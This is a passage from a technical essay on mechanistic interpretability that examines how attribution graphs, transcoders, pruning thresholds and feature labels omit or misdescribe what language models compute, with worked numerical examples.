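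If both features are equally active, their u parts cancel and their sum lies along v. Giving each an activation of a / (2 cos θ) reproduces the activity a·v exactly for any positive a, and two mirror-image features handle negative values. When θ is close to 90°, both features point almost entirely along u, a direction in which the original activity never varies. A second SAE could use another direction in place of u and reconstruct the activity equally well without having any feature similar to the first SAE's. Deleting d₂ alone would leave a large spurious component along u, so this ablation would make u look important.

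The proof shows that the reconstruction error cannot rule out the strange pair, but training may not produce it, because a penalty on the number of active features would favor the single feature v here.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined what training finds in a model built so that the researchers knew its true parts. They scored how closely the learned output vectors matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. SAEs scored between 0.365 and 0.469 across all configurations. Transcoders did better on every metric in every configuration. This supports using transcoders for circuit work, if the result carries over to models that weren't built for such a test.

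*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in place of the organism they care about. The comparison seems apt for the diagram, since what it shows may not hold in the original network, just as a result in mice may not hold in humans. But biologists often cannot run the same experiment on humans, whereas circuit researchers can intervene on the original network as easily as on the replacement model.

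### Disturbing the copy and the original

In a companion paper, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph for this prompt included a feature for Texas. When the researchers suppressed it and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original model produced this answer, so the experiment is evidence about that model, even though the features came from the transcoder.

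Addition allows more precise predictions. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the result. When Ameisen and colleagues inverted the features for an operand ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the other operand's digit twice. By the same reasoning, inverting the features for the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

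In such cases, the researchers usually disturb several features at once, try a range of layers, and choose to report the layer with the largest effect. They also often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, in one case −5 times the original value, because setting them to zero does not change the answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism and that the rest of the network keeps doing the same job.

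For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features in the original model with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank everything in the same order, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features matter to which others. But the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and the researchers held attention fixed. With attention fixed, a direct arrow between two features is almost certain to match the measured effect, since it follows from fixed weights. The informative part of the test is the indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third.

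They also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They applied corresponding perturbations at one position in both models and measured how much the activity changed at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37°) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size became badly wrong, and larger transcoders made this worse.

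The researchers suspect that part of the mismatch comes from freezing the normalization rather than from the features. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the running vector also raises the factor that divides it, which limits the effect. The local model keeps that factor fixed, so it lacks this limit. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the test does not count any difference that would have come from heads attending to different positions.

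The match is imperfect even within a single layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested whether transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models respond to tiny changes in each input as the original MLPs do. In late layers, the transcoders' readable features matched the MLP's responses less closely than a sparse set of its own neurons did, with cosine similarity lower by 0.1 to 0.2.

For these reasons, a graph is more credible over short distances than over long ones. An arrow that spans a layer or two has decent support, but a chain of arrows through ten layers is a hypothesis until someone changes the start of the chain in the original model and finds the predicted effect at the end.

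### Which moves omit and which misdescribe

Researchers make the following moves knowingly, and all of them serve readability:

| Move | Omitted or misdescribed | How far someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Put what the features miss into an error node | Omitted: what the error consists of | As far as better features allow |
| Delete the error nodes | Misdescribed: the features count as the whole MLP output | Fully, by adding the recorded errors back |
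| Freeze attention | Omitted: why information moved | By letting attention run, but the arrows stop being simple sums |
| Freeze normalization | Misdescribed as soon as anything changes: a varying factor counts as constant | By recomputing the factor, at the same cost |
| Let one feature write to many layers | Misdescribed, where the model works in several steps | With one transcoder per layer, which gives longer paths |

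An error node marks a part of the model's computation that the features don't explain. Its outgoing arrows show how much of a feature's input is unexplained, but it has no incoming arrows and no readable meaning. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. On prompts unlike the transcoder's training text, these nodes can hide almost everything the model does.

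A diagram without the error nodes falsely implies that the features add up to the real MLP output. Removing the nodes can also do damage out of proportion to the size of the errors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced errors as nodes in feature circuits, using SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The parents are". The errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance in activity. Yet removing the error nodes for the running vector severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm, plausibly because the running vector carries everything that earlier layers wrote, while a single layer's output is only one addition to it.

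With frozen attention, a diagram can be entirely accurate and still leave out the step that explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Language models complete this with "Sally" using induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it. The graph for Haiku has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has a similar gap. It traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

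Freezing attention is harmless only as long as the graph is used to describe the original prompt. If someone uses the same frozen model to predict what happens when a word changes, it may misdescribe the network, because the recorded weights would still point to the same positions as before, while the real heads might attend elsewhere.

Cross-layer features can introduce an inaccuracy of their own. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with one transcoder per layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed them into features at layer 1, which made it much easier to read. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph cannot show this interaction. If the original network also works this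 way, the shorter graph describes a process with several rounds as a single step, and the researchers say it would then be unfaithful.

The graphs also omit inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which is one reason it answers a question about Michael Jordan. A graph of only active features leaves out the suppressed ones. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works only if one already suspects what to look for.

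### Whether the errors have structure

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the contents of error nodes are not random noise, so leaving them unexplained may matter for understanding the model. They studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and borrowed the name "dark matter" for the part of the activity that the features leave unexplained. A linear function of the original activity vector predicted about half of the variance in the error vector (15 to 72% across SAEs) and usually most of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

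The result suggests that SAEs keep missing particular directions, and a bigger SAE might learn some of them. The rest of the error, which no linear formula predicted, looked harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed number of active features. A new SAE trained on this part alone left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the unpredicted part, which harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

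*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions against reading too much into the first of these figures. That figure is an average over the vector's coordinates, and it does not show that most of each error is predictable. Predicting an error vector's length also does not reveal its direction.

Later work supports the division into two parts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose SAEs, as one would expect if a narrow SAE has room for directions that a broad one misses. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) built a sparse replacement for attention layers, and its errors tended to be large on the same tokens as SAE errors. Because the two methods differ, this overlap suggests that something about those tokens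 is hard to express in a few features. The paper mentions very rare features and nonlinear or dense components as possible explanations.

All of these studies concern SAEs or attention, and cross-layer transcoders might fail differently. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it studied a transcoder with a known gap. It edited a single fact in a language model's weights and left the model's cross-layer transcoder unchanged. The share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error node fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely changed on prompts about neighboring facts. The error nodes had absorbed the new knowledge, and training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the score. A more lenient graph score fell by only about 0.06, so a reader who saw only that score could easily miss the change.

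The size of a reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on what remains of a layer's activity after subtracting a linear prediction from earlier layers. These SAEs reconstructed the activity less accurately than standard ones, but did less damage to the model's predictions when they replaced several layers at once.

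## Dropping the small contributions

A graph built from readable features is still far too large to read. On a short prompt, Ameisen and colleagues find roughly a hundred active features per token and sometimes millions of edges. They therefore prune the graph by scoring every node and edge on its contribution to the output and deleting those with low scores. Their default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Every deleted node and edge did something on that prompt. Whether deleting them is harmless depends on how their small contributions combine, which a ranking of single nodes doesn't show.

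### From edge weights to a ranking

An edge weight is the amount that one node adds to another, and it can be negative. The pruning procedure has five steps:

1. Replace each edge weight by its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights entering each node by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. For each node, add up the strengths of all paths from it to the output. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total is the node's influence.
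4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they hold 80% of the influence of all nodes combined.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the edges that make up the top 98%.

Counting paths one by one would take too long, so the third step uses matrix algebra. Let A be the matrix of shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. A contains all one-step paths. Squaring it multiplies the shares along every two-step path and adds up the results, cubing it does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other node is therefore

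B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges only run forward through the network, so the series ends at the longest path. If we multiply (I − A) by (I + A + A² + …), where I is the identity matrix, everything cancels except I. The sum in the second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A, and

B = (I − A)^−1 − I

When the graph includes several candidate output tokens, the researchers average their rows of B, weighted by each token's probability.

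A small invented graph illustrates the effect of dropping small contributions. The output gets 0.5 of its input from feature 1, 0.3 from feature 2 and 0.2 from an error node, which represents activity the features did not reproduce. Feature 2 gets 0.4 of its input from feature 1 and 0.6 from the same error node. Feature 1 gets all of its input from the input token.

| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
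|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Input token | 1 × 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Error node | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Feature 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The influences add up to 1.92, not 1, because the same influence counts again at every node it passes through. So keeping 80% of the total does not mean keeping 80% of what reaches the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that this reading of the threshold holds only "very roughly speaking", and that they picked the threshold by hand. Feature 2 ranks last by influence, and the default threshold removes it.

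### Two scores for what is left

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that researchers use to measure how much of a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens entirely through features. In the invented graph, the path through feature 1 alone contributes 0.5 and the path through both features contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of 0.62. The other 0.38 starts at the error node.

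The graph completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's inputs that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares with each node's influence as its weight. If the output itself has a weight of 1, the calculation is

(0.8 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.30) / (1 + 0.62 + 0.30) = 0.80

Researchers score a pruned graph by counting the deleted nodes as error. Removing feature 2 leaves only the path through feature 1. The replacement score then drops from 0.62 to 0.50, and the completeness score from 0.80 to 0.67.

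Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score because it counts the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, even when the rest is unexplained. If that share is 80% for every node on a path, completeness stays at 0.80 however long the path is, but only 64% of the influence survives two steps and 41% survives four. This is one reason why cross-layer transcoders, which shorten paths, have a much larger advantage over per-layer transcoders on the replacement score than on completeness. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone", the cross-layer graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With one transcoder per layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37.

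The names are not fully standardized. The glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) lists the versions used on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, where only features that belong to a group count towards either score. The glossary also describes influence as signed, but taking absolute values in the first step removes every sign. A feature with high influence may therefore have pushed the model away from its answer.

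### Where to cut

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses 0.04 for 99 nodes. Cutting it from 55 to 27 loses 0.12 for 28 nodes, about ten times as much per node. The loss per node rises steadily, and there is no clear boundary in these numbers between the circuit and the background. The default of 0.80 is a compromise between a readable graph and a complete one.

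The paper's introduction to the method describes pruning as reducing "the behavior explained" by only 20%. The 20% drop is in the completeness score, which is a share of absolute edge weights. Computing this score doesn't require running the model without the deleted nodes, so it cannot show whether the model would still answer "SG" without them.

The same threshold also produces graphs of different sizes for reasons that have little to do with how complicated the behavior is. Mazur and colleagues traced 86 features in an image generator, 51 in the part of the network that processes the image and 35 in the part that processes the text. The text graphs were smaller than the image graphs before pruning but larger afterwards. A few nodes held most of the influence in the image graphs, so fewer nodes were needed to reach 80% of it than in the text graphs, where the influence was spread more evenly.

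What counts as a small contribution also depends on the unit and the task. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, trained adjustable masks on whole layers, heads, MLPs and single neurons at the same time. They found that coarser methods had kept components in which many neurons were irrelevant to the task. They also found that every MLP in GPT-2 small was essential for the indirect-object task, but most could be removed for the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. A component that contributes little to one behavior may therefore contribute a lot to another, so a list of unimportant parts is only valid for the task it was made for.

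For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid building the full graph. They start at the output, trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a set number of nodes. Everything they have not reached counts as error. This saves a lot of computing, but a researcher can't look up what each missing node contributed, as is possible after ordinary pruning, because nobody has measured it.

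The paper's figures also omit features for reasons other than the size of their contribution. The researchers leave out features they consider "boring" but necessary, such as those that mark a prompt as a math problem, and they deliberately don't score the simplified figures. Leaving these features out is reasonable in a figure meant to show what is special about a prompt, but a reader can't infer that a missing feature had little influence.

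### When small contributions add up or cancel

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has 53 inputs, each of which depends only on the prompt. Three large ones contribute +1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, for a total of −0.6. Fifty small ones contribute +0.02 each, for a total of +1.0. The difference is +0.4, so the model gives "Mary" the higher logit.

The absolute values add up to 4.0. If a researcher keeps the largest inputs until they account for 80% of that total, the three large ones and ten of the small ones remain. Their sum is −0.4, so the pruned circuit gives the wrong answer, "John". At 90%, thirty small inputs remain and the two names are exactly tied. The replacement score would still be fairly high, at 0.80 for the first pruned circuit and 0.90 for the second.

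In the earlier example with a difference of 4.0, dropping the small heads only weakened the preference, but here dropping them reverses it. The completeness score cannot distinguish the two cases. A researcher could easily do so by reporting the signed total of the deleted inputs to the logits next to the kept total, since these inputs add up exactly in the local replacement model. For the 80% cut, the deleted total is +0.8 and the kept total is −0.4.

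Small contributions can cancel out, so their total size can overstate their effect. If fifty inputs add 0.02 each and fifty others subtract 0.02 each, their absolute weights total 2.0. Deleting all hundred lowers the completeness score but leaves the logits unchanged. Deleting only the positive or only the negative inputs distorts the result. For example, if two inputs contribute +0.50 and −0.49, a threshold between their absolute values keeps the first and drops the second, so the circuit's total is 0.50 where the network's is 0.01.

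In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that selecting edges by absolute score often produced circuits that misrepresented real models, because the selection could include too many edges that work against the answer. They studied edges between heads and MLPs, using a benchmark that tests how well circuits of various sizes match the full model. They tried reserving a minimum share of places for edges with positive scores, and combined this with an algorithm that looks for the best overall selection instead of adding edges greedily. The mismatch with the full model shrank in four of six combinations of model and task and grew in two. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it fell slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

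Two other results in the paper are more worrying for anyone who prunes by score. The researchers recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the same data, and 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small were positive in some samples and negative in others, so one can't tell from the scores whether deleting those edges should help or hurt. Their selection algorithm was also much better than the greedy one at maximizing the total score, yet the circuits it found were hardly more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' true importance.

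In an ablation test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that their influence score predicted the change in the model's output better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and that both did better than the feature's activation strength. But they ablated features one at a time, so the test supports the ranking of single features and doesn't test the assumption that several hundred low-ranked features can be dropped together.

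### Low scores for parts that matter

A part can also have a low score because it acts through other parts. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, work through the name movers. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that edge attribution patching, a popular fast method, drops some of these heads, although the indirect-object task depends on them. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a single edge carried a different value. Individually, the edges of the S-inhibition heads get low estimates, so they disappear when the researcher keeps only 6% of all edges.

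Gu and colleagues kept these heads by using the fast scores only for a lenient first cut, then training a mask on the remaining edges. Training adjusts the mask for all edges together, so it can identify edges that are useful only in combination. Their circuits had a logit difference of 3.42, compared with 3.13 for the fast method and 3.48 for a mask trained on the whole graph. The fast method took 4 seconds, theirs took 26 minutes, and the full mask took 49 minutes. They tested only one task on one small model, so the time saving may not carry over to others.

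Other parts score low because they are idle until something else fails, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In these experiments, removing one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. The paper also found that late MLP layers normally suppress the most likely token, so they can compensate by suppressing it less when an earlier part stops supporting it.

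Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They started with a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the loss with the direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

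If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that when many of the later attention heads were removed, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss. This self-repair appeared across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair with a fixed percentage.

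Some of it does not involve any backup part at all. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% to the final layer normalization. Removing a head tends to shorten the running vector, so the factor S that divides it falls to S′ and all remaining contributions count for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the factor falls so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in a factor that circuit researchers usually hold fixed offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

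MLP neurons account for another part of the compensation. Some of them partially erase what earlier components have written, and they erase less when the head's output is missing. Only a few neurons do this on any given prompt, but which ones do it varies by prompt, so nobody can simply add a fixed list of backups to the circuit.

Pruning removes backup parts from the graph because it measures influence in the intact model, where they contribute little. The pruned diagram then can't predict what happens when a name mover fails. Ablation scores have a related flaw. If two heads can each do the job alone, both look unimportant when ablated separately, so a researcher may delete both.

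Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that ruling out such surprises would require testing every combination of parts. For *n* parts, that takes 2^*n* runs, or about 2 × 10^43 for the heads of GPT-2 small. They instead learn a single ranking of parts to use for circuits of every size. At each training step, they pick a random number *k*, let roughly the top *k* parts run, replace the other parts' activity with activity from a different prompt, and adjust the ranking to reduce the damage. Their edge-level circuits averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the benchmark that Nikankin and colleagues used, against 1.95 for the runner-up. They concede that this score can reward a circuit for exceeding the full model's logit difference, which a circuit can do by leaving out parts that oppose the answer.

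A learned ranking can account for parts that work together, but it still forces every larger circuit to contain every smaller one. If the best single head is A and the best pair is B and C, no ranking can produce both. A trained mask may also come to depend on the values that replace the deleted parts. This adversarial pruning can produce a circuit that scores well without resembling the model.

### Answers made of many weak rules

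Pruning works best when a few parts produce most of the behavior. Arithmetic in language models seems to be an exception. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that models such as Llama3-70B and GPT-J do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each follow one or more simple rules. No single rule is a method for addition. Some neurons that affected the answer did not fit any rule the researchers had defined, though the researchers allowed that these neurons may belong to the bag if someone works out what they respond to.

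Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules behind the size and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku by running it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers. For 36 + 59, suppose one feature adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 90 to 99 and another adds 1 to the logits of all numbers ending in 5. Only 95 gets both increases, so if we prune either feature, ten numbers between 0 and 99 are tied for first place, even though the remaining feature still works correctly.

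The features also depend on each other more than the word "bag" suggests. Some act like entries in a lookup table. For instance, a feature that detects one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5, which combine with others to activate more precise ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore speak of a "graph of heuristics". In their 18-layer research model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. The graph for a single sum needs far fewer, but the same short list can't explain how the model adds every pair of numbers.

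Ameisen and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked for patterns in how a model represents numbers rather than for separate rules. The two found a small set of directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserves much of the model's ability to add. If the heuristics are partial views of this simpler structure, a researcher who deletes the weaker ones may remove the evidence for it. Ameisen and colleagues are not sure how well the two descriptions agree, since some of their important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the periodic pattern.

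### Summarizing the small parts instead of deleting them

Instead of deleting a part or giving it its own box, one can summarize it together with others, as a chemist does when explaining the pressure of a gas by the average energy of its molecules. Levy and Bechtel's account of organization in biology helps to decide when this is appropriate for a circuit. In their view, a system is organized to the extent that its parts contribute differently to what it does and that it matters which part interacts with which. A gas meets neither condition, since swapping two molecules of the same kind does not change the pressure.

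Swapping any two of the fifty +0.02 inputs in the example above leaves the output unchanged, so a single box labeled "fifty small inputs, +1.0 in total" is enough to show why the model prefers "Mary". Grouping the inputs in that box is an abstraction, whereas deleting them and running the rest is an idealization, which here reverses the answer.

A summary of the small inputs should include their spread as well as their total. Suppose the 50 small inputs vary from prompt to prompt, each with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the large ones always total −0.6. If the small inputs vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35. The logit difference then averages +0.4 and, assuming a roughly normal distribution, is positive on about 87% of prompts. Without the small inputs, the circuit would predict "John" every time.

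But if all fifty rise and fall together, the standard deviation of their sum is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, and the model gives "Mary" the higher score on only about 56% of prompts. The average is then a poor guide to the model's behavior, and the next step is to find out what makes the fifty vary together. It could be one earlier feature that feeds them all, which would belong in the diagram even though none of the fifty does.

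Backup heads should not go into such a summary. They meet both conditions, because they have a particular job and respond to the failure of particular other heads. An average taken in the intact model would hide the reason for including them. The arithmetic features are an intermediate case. Swapping the rule for sums ending in 5 for the one for sums ending in 7 would ruin the answer, so a single total for all the features is useless. A total for each kind of rule, with the connections between the kinds, might be enough.

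Deleting the small parts outright is safest when their contributions add up to nearly zero, vary little across prompts, and do not grow when something else is removed. Ranking the parts by size doesn't test any of these conditions.

### Training a network with fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training models with fewer connections to prune. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

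To compare these models with ordinary ones, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, with every deleted part held at its average over the training text. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well overall. The deleted parts also mattered less than they often do in ordinary models. A circuit could do its task almost alone, and performance fell sharply when the researchers ablated only the circuit. This suggests that the rest of the network could do little to take over.

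One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP detect whether a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges, so the diagram leaves out 32 connections that aren't needed for the task. A person could inspect all 32 by hand, but could hardly do the same for a component of an ordinary transformer.

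A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all previous tokens. The researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure outside the examples used to find the circuit is much better evidence than a high score on the original task.

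Even here the researchers had to simplify by hand, spending about a working day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. They removed nodes that the mask had kept unnecessarily, and in a few cases they merged nodes that seemed redundant and scaled up the one that remained. They warn that merging can hide that a node has several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights had an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so a weight that is negligible in one diagram may be essential in another.

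Making a model's weights sparser without changing its total size makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model can make up some of the difference, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems.

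A readable circuit in a specially trained model explains only that model, not the ones people use. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. "Bridges" before every attention and MLP layer translate activity between the two. They train the sparse model so that switching between the models partway through gives nearly the same predictions as the ordinary model alone. They describe the results as preliminary. The sparse model is also another kind of replacement model, and the translation between the two has its own errors.

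## Grouping and naming the parts that remain

A pruned graph can still have dozens or hundreds of nodes, while the published drawing has perhaps ten boxes. Researchers mostly do this reduction by hand. In the open-source tool by Hanna and colleagues, a user pins the nodes that look important, groups nodes with similar functions into one box, called a supernode, and names it. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups are and left that for readers to judge.

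### From the graph to "DAG"

Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one box, "Digital". Six later features that promote a D in the right place become "say D_", and a single feature becomes "say _A". The finished drawing has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which run through boxes like these to "say DAG" and the output. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention, which the method doesn't trace.

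One arrow now replaces all the edges between two boxes. Its strength is a weighted average over the members of the receiving box:

arrow = sum of (e × share of input from the sending box) / sum of e

An arrow's strength is the average fraction of input that the receiving box's features get from the sending box, with each feature weighted by e, the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own box. Suppose the receiving box has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the box, including 0.6 from the sending box. The second gets 0.5 of its input from the first feature and 0.1 from the sending box. The arrow's strength is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.43, which doesn't match either feature's fraction.

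Merging features into one box is an abstraction if the reader takes the box to mean "some features that do this job here". It leaves out how many features the box contains and how they differ. The "say _A" box looks like the "say D_" box but contains one feature rather than six, which is partly why reversing its sign had only a minor effect on the output.

Differences between features in the same category may matter on another prompt, where other members of the category may be active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box named "say 'during'" would therefore stand for different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another. The researchers say their manual grouping probably loses information.

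*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features according to written rules. Features only weakly related to the prompt or the output stay ungrouped, as do grammatical patterns unless they are central to the prompt. The rules also keep features for X apart from those that promote saying X and those that suppress saying it, which prevents some bad merges. Group names must have fewer than five words and cover at most two concepts. This keeps the diagram readable, but a group that responds to three concepts can't be named accurately.

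### Labels that claim too much

A feature's name also implies when the feature will be active, and that implication can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say a major source of error is the gap between their interpretations and what features really represent. They call their interpretations "much too coarse" to explain exactly when features are active.

Their runs on all 10,000 sums let them check this for addition. One feature detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, though they had judged from ordinary text that it detected sums ending in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59. But of the 1,000 pairs whose sum ends in 5, only 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, counting both orders, so the "sum ends in 5" label is wrong about the other 800.

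The wrong label also hides a step that the model needs. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Pairing the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 gives the same combined input, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those pairs. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot be computed directly from the two numbers. It needs intermediate features for particular pairs, such as the 6-and-9 detector. A drawing that labels this detector "sum ends in 5" wrongly implies that the model gets the sum's last digit directly from the two numbers.

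This label was a mistake that the researchers later noticed. In other cases they knew a label didn't fit. Their box for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They kept the feature because it shares something relevant to the prompt with the others in the box, so the label is an idealization.

A diagram usually shows only that a feature was active, not how strongly. Weak activations often occur on a mixture of unrelated inputs, so a label based on the strongest examples fits them less well. Printing the activation value beside the label would show the strength, but it wouldn't correct the label.

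### When a chain becomes one step

Cross-layer transcoders merge some steps before anyone groups features into boxes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the graph built with one transcoder per layer. Part of the difference is that the cross-layer graph omits a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

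There is a good case for collapsing such chains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) argues that single-layer transcoders tend to find the same feature again at each layer, although it is conceptually one computation. The running vector also tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to read it. If each Copenhagen feature only passes the signal on to the next, a single box omits little more than the number of repetitions. It also lets the researcher keep tracing the signal when one link is missing.

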